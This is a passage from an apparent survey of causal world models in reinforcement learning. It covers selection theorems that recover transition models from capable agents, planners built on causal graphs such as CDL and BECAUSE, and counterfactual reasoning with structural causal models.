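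Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the assumption that an agent's decision does not affect its reward through the environment, an effect called mediation. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of a program that controls a sprinkler. The program is rewarded when the grass is wet and penalized for using water, so its decision affects the reward both directly and through the grass.

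The workshop paper uses the same kind of switching point in a worked example where A and B are binary variables and the agent earns a reward when its decision matches A. With B set to 0, the agent switches at q = 5/7, so the probability that A is 0 must be 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7. With B set to 1, the same method gives 0.1. Changing B changes the probability, so B is a cause of A.

To apply this to a sequential task, Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier decision as one more variable, governed by a fixed policy. They can then recover the arrows from one step to the next as well as the arrows within a step, like the one between the lamp and the motor. Two steps are enough if the rules stay the same over time, but the result can mislead if the rules change. For example, if both steps fall in the rainy season, irrigation might appear to have no effect on the soil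 because the rain has already soaked it.

This covers Markov decision processes, including partially observed ones, but under strong assumptions. The workshop version requires a complete list of the relevant variables, the exact reward function, and the optimal policy for every possible mixture of interventions. It also requires knowing in advance which variables the decision affects within the same time step, and how. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) still lists scalable algorithms as future work and discusses suboptimal agents as a setting to explore.

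A planner with a causal model can use it to prepare for outside changes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that represents the state as separate variables and treats each change as an intervention on them. When it is uncertain what has changed, the planner keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible changes. Suppose the robot's model includes the lamp starting the motor and gives a 10% chance that someone has removed the bulb. Four failed presses in a row would raise this to 64%, so the planner would soon have reason to lift the load by hand. The paper proves that a mathematical property that makes planning under partial observation tractable still holds when the possible changes are included.

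### What pursuing many goals requires

In 2025, Richens and colleagues studied agents whose goals change while their environment stays the same. They proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model, even if its designers never gave it one.

A goal here is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Given a goal, the agent chooses actions based on what has happened so far. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. If δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy. The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states that the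 agent can observe fully, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other.

The proof again depends on when an agent switches between two options. Recall the driver whose bridge is jammed with probability 0.2. Suppose the driver can choose between two goals for the next ten trips over the bridge: leave by the front door today and meet at most r jams, or leave by the back door today and meet more than r. The driver can't influence the jams, so the best policy is to use the door for the more likely outcome.

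| r | Probability of at most r jams | Probability of more than r jams | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Back |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Back |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Front |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Front |

The driver switches at r = 2, so the typical number of jams in ten trips is 2 and the chance of a jam is about 0.2. This estimate is rough, because any probability from about 0.16 to 0.26 would lead to the same choices. With 100 trips, the driver switches at r = 20, which narrows the range to about 0.196 to 0.206. Asking the same questions about other states, actions and outcomes would reveal the rest of the transition model.

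An imperfect driver may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two challenges are close enough in difficulty. With δ = 0.5, the driver could wrongly choose the front door at r = 1, since 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. The driver would have to choose correctly in every other row, so the estimate would be 0.1 or 0.2.

Richens and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error in each estimated probability, P̂:

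|P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability P(s′|s,a). For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 when n = 10, 0.06 when n = 100 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does so for goals of depth 1,000, the limit is again about 0.06.

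The limit is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's condition without having learned about some unlikely transitions, even ones that matter a great deal for a particular task.

For n = 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that if an agent's goals must all come true immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. If the bridge is the best way to reach some state, the agent should take it whether the chance of success is 0.9 or 0.2. The theorem does not apply to Dyna-Q, even though each of Dyna-Q's updates looks only one step ahead.

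They also tested whether the method works for agents that don't meet the theorem's condition. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4%. At least in a world this small, the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that fails completely at a few goals.

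Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, because an agent trained without an explicit model will still encode a world model if it becomes good enough at enough long-term goals. The Q-learning driver described earlier is not a counterexample, because it has learned to pursue only one goal.

### New goals and new environments

An agent needs different amounts of causal knowledge under the two theorems. A transition table is enough to plan for any goal that involves the lamp and the motor, such as lighting the lamp three times in a row or getting the motor to run within two presses. The robot can do this without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs that knowledge to be ready for someone removing the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing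 new goals in the same one.

The 2024 results also support this ordering. An agent that adapts to every local intervention while pursuing a single reward has learned a causal model, which it could use to find good policies for other rewards that depend on the same variables. Learning to handle every local intervention is therefore enough, in principle, to handle these new goals, but the reverse is not true.

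The comparison combines theorems about different settings, since the 2024 theorem excludes the decision processes that the 2025 theorem is about. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension closes much of that gap for optimal agents. The lamp and motor example shows the basic point without either theorem, because the same table supports every goal but doesn't determine the effect of removing the bulb. A transition function does contain some causal knowledge, and Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much an agent needs to pursue many goals.

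### Agents that hedge, forget or sometimes fail

Results that infer an agent's internal structure from its performance are called selection theorems. The 2025 version assumed that the agent never acts at random, sees the complete state, and performs reasonably well on every goal in the set. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

An agent could hedge by choosing at random. A driver who tosses a coin to choose a door succeeds half the time whatever the chance of a jam, which is always at least half as good as the best choice. Someone who knows nothing about the bridge can therefore meet the condition on these goals with δ = 0.5 by tossing a coin. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that δ below 0.5 is enough to recover a model from agents that randomize, although the error bound is looser than for agents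 that don't. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes.

The same paper reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. "At most 20 jams in 100 trips" is a single goal that covers every sequence of 100 trips with no more than 20 jams. Cifuentes shows that goals combining only two sequences are enough. The number of these goals still grows exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than the number of all possible goals.

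Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement for every goal with one for average performance. The argument rests on the cost of hedging. If the better option succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, an agent that chooses the worse one with probability w loses a fraction

w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

of the best possible success rate. For the driver, tossing a coin costs 44% at r = 0, where the right door is obvious, but only 20% at r = 1. An agent that does well on average must therefore choose correctly most of the time when the options are far apart, and these choices indicate roughly where the switching point lies.

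The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In the 2025 theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, provided δ stays below 1, but in Nayebi's, the limit on the error includes a part proportional to the average shortfall, which remains however deep the goals are. Nayebi's result also limits only the average error over all transitions, so an agent could be badly wrong about a few of them.

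Nayebi also examines what kind of causal knowledge the recovered model represents. If choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, the model approximates P(s′|s,do(a)). In general, the model doesn't show which of two variables in the same state causes the other, so the lamp and motor problem remains even for an agent that performs perfectly on all these goals. The model doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions either.

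Nayebi proves that an agent that can see only part of the state needs memory to perform well. Before pressing anything, the colour-blind agent at the two-button door should bet that button B will fail, but once A has failed, it should bet that B will work. The door looks the same both times, so an agent whose memory does not distinguish the two situations must sometimes make the wrong bet. An agent with a low average shortfall on such bets must therefore remember the differences that affect them.

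These yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi addresses this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. By varying that chance, an observer can find where the agent switches, which reveals the probability it assigns to the event, much as the driver's choice of door revealed the probability of a jam.

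### Encoding a model and planning with it

The selection theorems prove that someone could calculate a transition model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent itself ever does so. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorems don't prove that capable agents plan with a model. A program could meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem by looking up the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table, and an observer could still recover the transition probabilities from its actions. Such a table would be impractical for deep goals because there are far too many of them, so a real agent must store its knowledge more compactly. A transition model is one compact way to do this, which makes it plausible that capable agents plan with one. Dyna clearly does, because its program draws imagined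 steps from a stored model.

An agent's world model can also contain more than its actions show. In Nijjer's experiments, DreamerV3's policy lost a skill but its world model stayed accurate, so judging the agent only by its actions would have underestimated the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and note that examining a network's internal activity may uncover knowledge that its behaviour does not.

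Researchers can test whether a network uses such knowledge by altering its internal activity and checking whether its behavior changes. Richens and Everitt describe a well-known example, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity represented the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in the training data. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the current state. To show that an agent plans with a transition model, researchers would need to alter its representation of an action's results and find that its plan changes accordingly.

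## Does building a causal graph into the planner help?

The transition table for the lamp and motor fits several different causal graphs, so a planner cannot use it to predict what will happen when someone removes the bulb. Some researchers therefore build a causal graph into the world model. They also hope the model will need less data and keep working when irrelevant parts of the world change.

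Most of these planners follow the same recipe:

1. Choose the variables that describe the state, such as the angle of each door in a room and the time on the clock. This gives a factored state, which consists of several separate variables instead of one indivisible label.
2. For each variable, find out which variables and actions affect its value at the next step. These are its parents in the graph.
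3. Train a separate predictor for each variable, using only its parents as inputs.
4. Combine the predictors to simulate rollouts, and plan with these as with any other world model.

For the second step, researchers either run a statistical test for each possible arrow or penalise the model for every input it uses.

### Why a sparse graph needs less data

If ten yes-or-no variables describe a room, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. For each action, a full transition table has a row for every current state, with 1,023 free probabilities in each row. If the variables change independently once the state and action are fixed, ten separate predictors can replace this table. If each variable also has only two parents, each predictor needs four rows, one for each combination of the parents' values.

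| Model | Probabilities to learn per action | Rows in each table |
|---|---|---|
| Full transition table | 1,047,552 | 1,024 |
| Ten predictors, each using all ten variables | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| Ten predictors, each using two parents | 40 | 4 |

Suppose a good estimate takes 100 examples of each row, and the data cover the rows evenly. The agent then needs 102,400 transitions per action without the graph but only about 400 with it, because every transition adds an example to all ten small tables. In 400 transitions the agent can visit at most 400 of the 1,024 states, but the model can also predict what will happen in the others, since they are new combinations of values it has already seen.

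This efficiency depends on the variables changing independently within a step, which the lamp and motor don't do. Each comes on half the time, so two separate predictors would predict that the lamp is on and the motor off after a quarter of all presses, which never happens. A model could represent the link with an arrow between the lamp and the motor, but ordinary presses don't reveal which way the arrow should point. Arrows that run from one step to the next don't have this problem because they must point forward in time. The method is therefore most useful for predicting unfamiliar states, and it doesn't solve the missing-bulb problem on its own.

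### Testing for an arrow

An influential version of the recipe comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*. Their method, CDL, tests whether variable i affects the next value of variable j by predicting j with and without i. It then calculates the average of

ln [ P(next j | action, all variables) / P(next j | action, all variables except i) ]

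This average is the conditional mutual information. If leaving out the clock makes the predictions for a door no worse, the average is 0 and CDL draws no arrow from the clock to the door. Suppose a light copies a switch nine times in ten, and the switch is on half the time. Knowing the switch's position raises the predicted probability that the light matches it from 0.5 to 0.9, and lowers the probability that it doesn't from 0.5 to 0.1. The average is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37, far above the cutoffs of around 0.01 that CDL used.

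One such test per possible arrow is enough if the agent observes the complete state, no variable affects another within a step, and some more technical conditions hold. With d variables, training a new model for every test would take about d² networks. CDL needs only d, because each of its networks can make predictions with any input masked.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. In one, changing an object's colour changed the colours of others, following a hidden causal graph. In the other, a robot arm worked at a table with three cubes, only one of which it could move, and three markers that drifted without touching anything. CDL correctly classified at least 99% of the possible arrows in the colour environment and 90% in the robot environment.

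CDL found only 61% of the real arrows, mainly because the arm seldom bumped into the cubes it couldn't move. The 90% figure is higher because most of the possible arrows don't exist, and leaving those out also counts as correct. The researchers also chose the final cutoff by comparing the results with the true graph, which nobody has in a new environment.

### When something irrelevant changes

On states like those in training, CDL predicted about as well as dense models, which use every variable to predict every other. The researchers also tested the models on states where irrelevant variables, such as the positions of the markers, had values unlike any in the training data. CDL's accuracy hardly changed, but the dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex settings.

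Some of these tests were extreme. In the colour environment, the main test spread the objects' positions at least 100,000 times as widely as in training. One of the dense models still matched CDL on the simplest graph at a tenth of that spread, and on the other two graphs at a hundredth. But on the robot's table, the same model failed badly after a much milder change.

Sparsity alone did not prevent the problem. A rival method that allowed each variable only one parent, chosen afresh at each step, predicted 88% of colours correctly in familiar states but only 36% in unfamiliar ones. CDL predicted 97% correctly in both. In another environment, where heavy objects pushed lighter ones around a small grid, learning the graph gave CDL no advantage, because every object could affect every other and the correct graph therefore had all possible arrows.

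An irrelevant variable can also mislead a policy. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for opening a door with a lever. A light comes on when the door is open. An ordinary model may learn to predict the reward partly from the light, and a policy trained on its rollouts may rely on the light too.

C-MBPO adds a causal graph to MBPO. It collects some transitions, uses them to estimate the causal parents of the reward and of each state variable, and trains a predictor for each. Late in training, the policy learns only from imagined transitions.

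Caron and colleagues tested C-MBPO on a small numerical version of the door problem, with one variable for the door and one for the light. The highest possible average reward was 20 per episode. In the original environment, C-MBPO earned 19.1 and both MBPO and the model-free SAC earned 18.6. When the researchers fixed the light at zero, C-MBPO still earned 19.1, but SAC fell to 17.6 and MBPO to 17.0. When they reversed the link between door and light, SAC fell to 9.6 and MBPO to 1.3. MBPO did worse than SAC here because both its policy and the reward predictions the policy trained on depended on the light.

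C-MBPO could learn to ignore the light because small random errors made it disagree with the door in some of the data. If they had always matched exactly, no test could have shown which one the reward depended on. The experiment also had only two state variables, and an agent that had occasionally seen the light fail in training might have learned to ignore it without a graph.

### A graph for offline data

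An agent that learns from a fixed record cannot go and collect the cases it lacks. Lin, Ding and colleagues, in *BECAUSE* (2024), developed a graph-based method for this setting, where hidden causes may also have influenced the recorded actions. They write the transition model as

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

where φ turns the state and action into a list of features, μ does the same for the next state, and M is a matrix that connects the two lists. The non-zero entries of M are the arrows of the graph. Training alternates between improving the features and testing which entries of M the data support. The planner is also deliberately pessimistic: it subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward of any action whose effects the model is unsure about.

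The researchers compared BECAUSE with ten other methods, including a version of CDL, on 18 tasks based on lifting a block, unlocking doors and simulating road accidents. In half of the tasks, something changed between training and testing. In the lifting task, for instance, a block's colour was correlated with its position in the training data, and this correlation changed in the test. BECAUSE had the highest success rate on eight of the nine unchanged tasks and eight of the nine changed ones. The researchers also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed.

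| Version of BECAUSE | Success, unchanged tasks | Success, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Optimistic instead of pessimistic planning | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| No causal discovery, all connections allowed | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| Graph estimated from all the data, without repeated updates | 39.3% | 25.2% |

Learning the graph clearly helped, even on the unchanged tasks. But on the changed tasks, where a causal graph should matter most, pessimism contributed just as much. In the last row, a graph estimated the wrong way was worse than having no graph. Lin and colleagues assume that the same arrows hold in training and testing, and they acknowledge that this may fail over long tasks or in changing environments.

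### Acting to correct the graph

If a model's causal graph is missing an arrow, the model cannot learn the effect that arrow represents, however much data it later receives. An agent that is still able to act can fix this by seeking out situations where its graph is likely to be wrong.

CDL does so by comparing its sparse predictor with a dense one trained on the same data. If the dense predictor does better on some transition, the graph is probably missing an arrow, so the agent earns a reward for collecting more transitions like it. On the robot's table, this gave a graph that was 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.1% for choosing skills at random and 88.9% for seeking out whatever was hardest to predict. The last strategy kept the arm moving the same cube, because a moving cube is hard to predict, instead of finding out what the other cubes do. The gain is small, but one percentage point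 corresponds to five or six arrows.

Finding false arrows in a causal graph requires a different kind of experiment. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and learns to predict the sunrise from the crowing. The prediction fails if they move somewhere without roosters. To test whether one variable really raises another, the paper's method rewards the agent for making the first as high as possible while keeping the second as low as possible. In the rooster example, this would mean waking the rooster at midnight. The agent adds the results to its data, learns a new graph, and uses that graph to design the next experiment.

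If some graph fits the environment perfectly, random behaviour would eventually produce the same evidence, but this can take far too long. If reaching an informative situation requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent gets there about once in a million attempts. Until then, a misleading variable that works everywhere else gives the lowest prediction error. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right graph as the one with the smallest worst-case error across all policies. This favours a variable that predicts fairly well everywhere over one that predicts perfectly in some situations and fails in others.

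In a grid world with food, keys and chests, their agents learned better causal graphs than agents that acted at random or pursued only the environment's reward. The researchers wrote the function that supplied the variables by hand, and the predictors were linear. They judged success by the accuracy of the graph, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would plan better with it.

### Tracing an action to its reward

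A causal graph can help people understand a planner even if it doesn't improve the plans. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses one to explain why an agent chose an action. The method first learns a single graph for all actions with tests like CDL's. Each predictor learns how much weight to give each parent under each action, and the explanation keeps only the parents with large weights. Finally, the method simulates the next few steps and searches the graph for paths that lead from the action to a reward.

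In one test, an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II earned a reward for every soldier it produced. The method explained that the agent built supply depots, which earn no reward themselves, because they allow it to build barracks, which produce soldiers, and because the number of depots limits the number of soldiers. This kind of explanation is hard to get from Dyna's Q-values, which store only how good an action is.

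The researchers built an environment with misleading correlations and known dependencies to measure accuracy. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for every action and 90.0% when relying on the weights without first learning a graph. In StarCraft, the weights alone produced explanations such as "the number of supply depots grows naturally with time."

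Such an explanation can still be incomplete. In StarCraft, having more workers brings in more money, but the method missed this causal link because the agent had explored it too little. In a moon-landing task, Yu and colleagues trained the model after the policy was finished, so the model could describe the effects of the agent's actions but had not influenced which actions the agent chose. The StarCraft explanation is more likely to reflect the agent's own reasoning, because the policy was trained on predictions from the same model that produced the explanation.

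### Finding the variables in pixels

So far, people have usually supplied the variables for the causal graph. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds, which was too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues reduced the state to six. The problem is harder for a robot with a camera. Pixels are not useful causal variables, because the same pixel can show a cube at one moment and the table at the next.

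A network can compress an image into a shorter list of numbers, but nothing in ordinary training makes each number correspond to one thing in the world. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that predicting passively observed events cannot establish what would happen under other actions. A model also needs something such as data on actions, causal assumptions, a division of the scene into objects, or signals that tie its internal state to the world.

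Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add several of these to existing world models. Training has three stages:

1. The ordinary world model learns to encode images as a set of objects and to predict the next encoding after an action.
2. The researchers freeze it and train an extra module that passes the encoding through a learned causal graph. In this stage, the module also learns to match the true positions and velocities from the simulator.
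3. They freeze everything except the predictor and retrain it on a mixture of the original encoding and the module's output.

The arrows in this graph connect variables within the same step, so time doesn't prevent them from forming loops. The module needs a penalty for loops that ordinary training can reduce gradually. If A is the matrix of arrow strengths between d variables and B contains their squares, the penalty is

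tr(exp(B)) − d = tr(B) + tr(B²)/2 + tr(B³)/6 + …

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of B² adds up the two-step routes from a variable back to itself, B³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. Since no term can be negative, the total is zero only when the graph has no loops.

Ding and colleagues added the module to eight world models in four simulated environments. In the main test, they changed one variable in the simulator, such as an object's position, ran the simulation forward, and checked whether the model could pick out the correct next image. The module improved the score in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and environment, lowered it in 10 and left one unchanged. In the physics environment, where three bodies attract each other by gravity, two models' scores rose from about 11% to 41%. In the chemistry environment, which resembles CDL's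 colour changes, the best score, 53%, came from a model without the module.

A further experiment in the physics environment suggests that the graph was not the main reason for the gains. One model rose from 11.5% to 31.0% with the full procedure, but it reached 27.7% without the causal module. The same model with the module had scored 15.0% in the main comparison, so other details of training made a large difference. The procedure also relied heavily on the simulator. When the module wasn't trained to match the simulator's true state, the share of ordinary one-step predictions that picked out the correct image fell from 91% to 9%. The method therefore doesn't yet show how to find causal variables from a camera alone.

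### Arrows that come and go

Even with the right variables, a single graph may describe the world poorly. Luczkow (2020), in *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of identical balls bouncing in a box. Two balls affect each other only when they collide. Over a long enough period every pair collides, so the graph for the whole environment has an arrow from every ball to every other, and the saving from the counting example disappears. At most moments, though, no balls are colliding, and each ball's next position depends only on that ball.

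Luczkow proposes learning a local graph for each step. One function takes the current state and action and produces the graph, and another predicts the next state using only the arrows in that graph. Ten balls have 90 possible arrows between them, and a step with one collision needs only two. But the first function still has to use the states of all the balls to predict which ones are about to collide, so part of the difficulty has moved from predicting the outcome to predicting the graph.

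If a model uses the current values to choose each variable's parents in the causal graph, unusual values can lead it to choose the wrong parents. Wang, Xiao and colleagues identify this weakness in the rival method that predicted only 36% of colours correctly on unfamiliar states. They also see the appeal of such local graphs, because a cube depends on a robot's hand only while the hand is touching it.

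Many of the contacts in a robot's environment depend on the action it takes. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) therefore propose a model that generates a new graph for each action a planner considers. Suppose a red block stands between a robot's gripper and a blue block. If the gripper pushes the red block into the blue one, the graph has an arrow from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one. If the gripper lifts the red block instead, the second arrow may disappear. The strength of each arrow depends on properties such as mass and friction, which the model infers from what has happened so far.

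The model applies the same learned rules to every object of a given type, so adding a third block adds possible arrows to the graph but no parameters. The graph also simplifies comparing two actions. If neither action affects an object, the model makes the same prediction for it both times, and any error in that prediction cancels out. This would reduce the shared errors that complicate planning with ordinary world models. Yang and colleagues support the design with proofs and a detailed plan for experiments, but they report no experimental results.

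### Would a larger model do as well?

A large enough network, trained on enough data, could learn which inputs to ignore without a graph. In the counting example, the dense predictors would eventually give the right answers too. The graph is learned from the same transitions as a dense model, so it adds no observations, only the assumption that each variable has few causes and that these stay the same when other things change. If that assumption is wrong, as it was for the objects pushing each other around a grid, the graph is of little use.

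Some evidence suggests that a causal graph does not help agents learn ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues compared their sparse causal model with the same network using a full graph, and with a standard dense network. On four tasks, agents learned about equally well with all three. The researchers had not expected the sparse model to do better. They wanted to know how much performance they would lose by using a model that could explain its decisions.

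When data is scarce, though, a causal graph can help. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) presents a planner that estimates a probability for each arrow instead of settling on one graph. On two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing an object with an arm, it did better than larger, more powerful models early in training and about as well or better as data accumulated. We would expect this from the counting example.

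Making a model larger is less likely to help when the training data are misleading. If the light and the door nearly always agree, the data give a larger network little basis for relying on the door instead of the light. It needs examples where they disagree. The earlier results for the robot model DreamDojo are consistent with this, since making it seven times larger did not improve its response to actions taken from another recording. A dense model trained on more varied data might match the graph-based methods, but those methods need varied data as well. CDL missed arrows for cubes the arm rarely touched, and the StarCraft agent failed to learn the value of workers.

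The existing comparisons match different things:

| Comparison | What the researchers kept the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDL and dense models | Training data and, roughly, the number of parameters | Similar on familiar states, CDL better on unfamiliar ones |
| BECAUSE with and without causal discovery | The rest of the method | Better with it on both kinds of task |
| Yu and colleagues' model with a learned or full graph | The network design | About equal on ordinary tasks |
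| CausalVAE procedure with and without the causal module | The staged training | Slightly better with it in the physics environment |

None of these comparisons equalises computation. CDL, for example, trains its networks to predict with all the inputs, with one input missing and with the parents alone, so it uses more computation per transition than a dense model of the same size. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same computation and data, then increase the computation to see whether the gap on unfamiliar states closes. Yang and colleagues plan to compare WhatIf with dense networks and leave open whether explicit mechanisms will beat equally expressive models without them.

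## Can a planner say what would have happened under another action?

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how chance affected a particular outcome. After a plan fails, someone may want to know whether another action would have worked at that moment, with the same luck. A transition model is often not enough to answer this, even if it is perfectly accurate and the agent learned it from its own experience.

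### What-if and hindsight questions

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of counterfactual question. A what-if question omits the outcome: "What if I had shot instead of passing?" A hindsight question takes the outcome into account: "I passed and we didn't score. Would a shot have gone in?"

An agent that learns online can answer what-if questions from its transition model. It observes everything that influenced its choice, so knowing which action it chose adds no information about the situation. For example, if it passed instead of shooting, the chance that a shot would have scored is the chance that a shot scores in that state.

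In their soccer example, a healthy player close to the goal scores with a shot only if the goalkeeper is injured, which has probability 1/2, so the answer to the what-if question is 1/2. Now suppose the player holds on to the ball and the team scores a moment later. This could have happened only if the goalkeeper was injured, so an earlier shot would certainly have scored. P(score | state, shot) is still 1/2 because it does not condition on the later goal.

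Because the coach cannot see the players' health, a transition model is not enough even for what-if questions. A player who was close to the goal and didn't shoot must have been injured, so a shot would have had no chance of scoring. Neither the success rate in the match records nor the effect of ordering every close player to shoot gives this answer.

### Two worlds with the same transition model

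Suppose actions a and b each succeed half the time, and a hidden coin toss determines the result. The toss may affect both actions in the same way, as rain does for a farmer choosing between beans and peas, or in opposite ways, as it does for a gambler choosing between heads and tails.

| How the actions depend on the coin | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | After a fails, would b have worked? |
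|---|---|---|---|
| In the same way | Both succeed | Both fail | Certainly not |
| In opposite ways | a succeeds, b fails | a fails, b succeeds | Certainly |

Each row is a different structural causal model, but both have the same transition model, P(success | a) = P(success | b) = 1/2. The agent can try a on one toss and b on the next, but never both on the same toss, so its experience looks the same in either world, however long it explores. If a and b depended on two separate coins, the transition model would again be the same, and b would have worked half the time. The agent could learn which sides make b succeed if it saw the coin after each attempt, but not if it sees only success or failure.

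A transition model does sometimes narrow down the answer. If a succeeds with probability p and b with probability q, then after a fails, the probability that b would have succeeded is between

max(0, (q − p)/(1 − p)) and min(1, q/(1 − p))

For the coin, this range runs from 0 to 1, so any value is possible. But if a works 10% of the time and b works 90%, the range is from 0.89 to 1, because in every 100 occasions, at most 10 of b's 90 successes can coincide with successes of a. The other 80 or more must fall among the 90 occasions when a fails.

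*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) showed that even a fully specified Markov decision process can fit several structural causal models that disagree about what would have happened under another action. This problem disappears when transitions are deterministic. In Sutton's mazes, the same move from the same square always had the same result unless the maze changed, so Dyna's table could show what would have happened under any move the agent had tried there.

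### Inferring what chance did

Given a structural causal model, an agent can answer a hindsight question in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. If a failed, the coin landed tails.
2. Change the action from a to b, and leave the coin as it was.
3. Predict the result again. With tails, b fails if the coin affects both actions in the same way, and succeeds if it affects them in opposite ways.

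To estimate what would have happened under another action, an agent first infers the random noise from what it observed, then predicts the outcome of the other action with that same noise. If the evidence leaves several values of the noise possible, the agent weights the prediction for each value by its probability given the evidence. An ordinary rollout skips the inference and samples new noise, so it predicts what could happen under the other action in general.

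*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used these steps to train a policy. Its method, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the circumstances the agent faced in a recorded episode and simulates what other actions would have achieved in those circumstances. It then trains the policy on the simulated episodes, giving more weight to those with high returns.

The test used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which an agent had 50 moves to push three boxes onto three targets. The agent could not pull boxes, so a wrong push could make the puzzle unsolvable. At each step, each square appeared empty with probability 0.9 regardless of what was there, so the agent had to work out the layout over many steps.

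An ordinary model-based method has to generate puzzles for the agent to practise on, and many of these had no solution. The counterfactual method inferred the real layout from a whole recorded episode and simulated ten new attempts at it. The resulting policy did better than policies trained on generated puzzles or on layouts inferred from only the first observation. Inferring the layout also made it possible to evaluate a policy accurately without running it, and the evaluation error shrank as the method used more of each recording.

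Buesing and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the system the exact rules of the game, showing the true layouts during training to the network that inferred them, and using an already trained expert to help generate the simulated attempts. With the rules known and the layout fixed, every move had a definite result, so the ambiguity of the coin example did not arise. They also warn that a system that infers the circumstances wrongly may attribute bad luck to the agent's action and then overestimate the alternatives.

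*Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to physical properties. Its model estimates hidden quantities such as mass and friction from how objects moved, then predicts how they would have moved if the starting scene, rather than an agent's action, had been different.

### Comparing actions under the same luck

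Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to make counterfactual predictions directly. Their counterfactual world model takes in an observed transition along with the usual state and action, and predicts what a different action would have led to if the random factors had been the same. They liken this to editing a picture instead of generating a new one.

They use these predictions to assign credit to actions. A policy-gradient method improves a policy by adjusting its parameters, θ, after each trajectory in the direction

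(G − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

G is the return that followed action a, and b is the baseline return it is compared with. The remaining factor is the direction that increases the probability of a in state s. The method therefore makes an action more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

Luck can easily reverse this signal. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and luck adds or subtracts 10. If the agent takes the good action and has bad luck, its return is −9. A separate trajectory with the bad action and good luck returns 10, so the difference is −19 and the method discourages the good action. With the same bad luck, the bad action would have returned −10, and the difference would have been 1, which is how much better the good action is.

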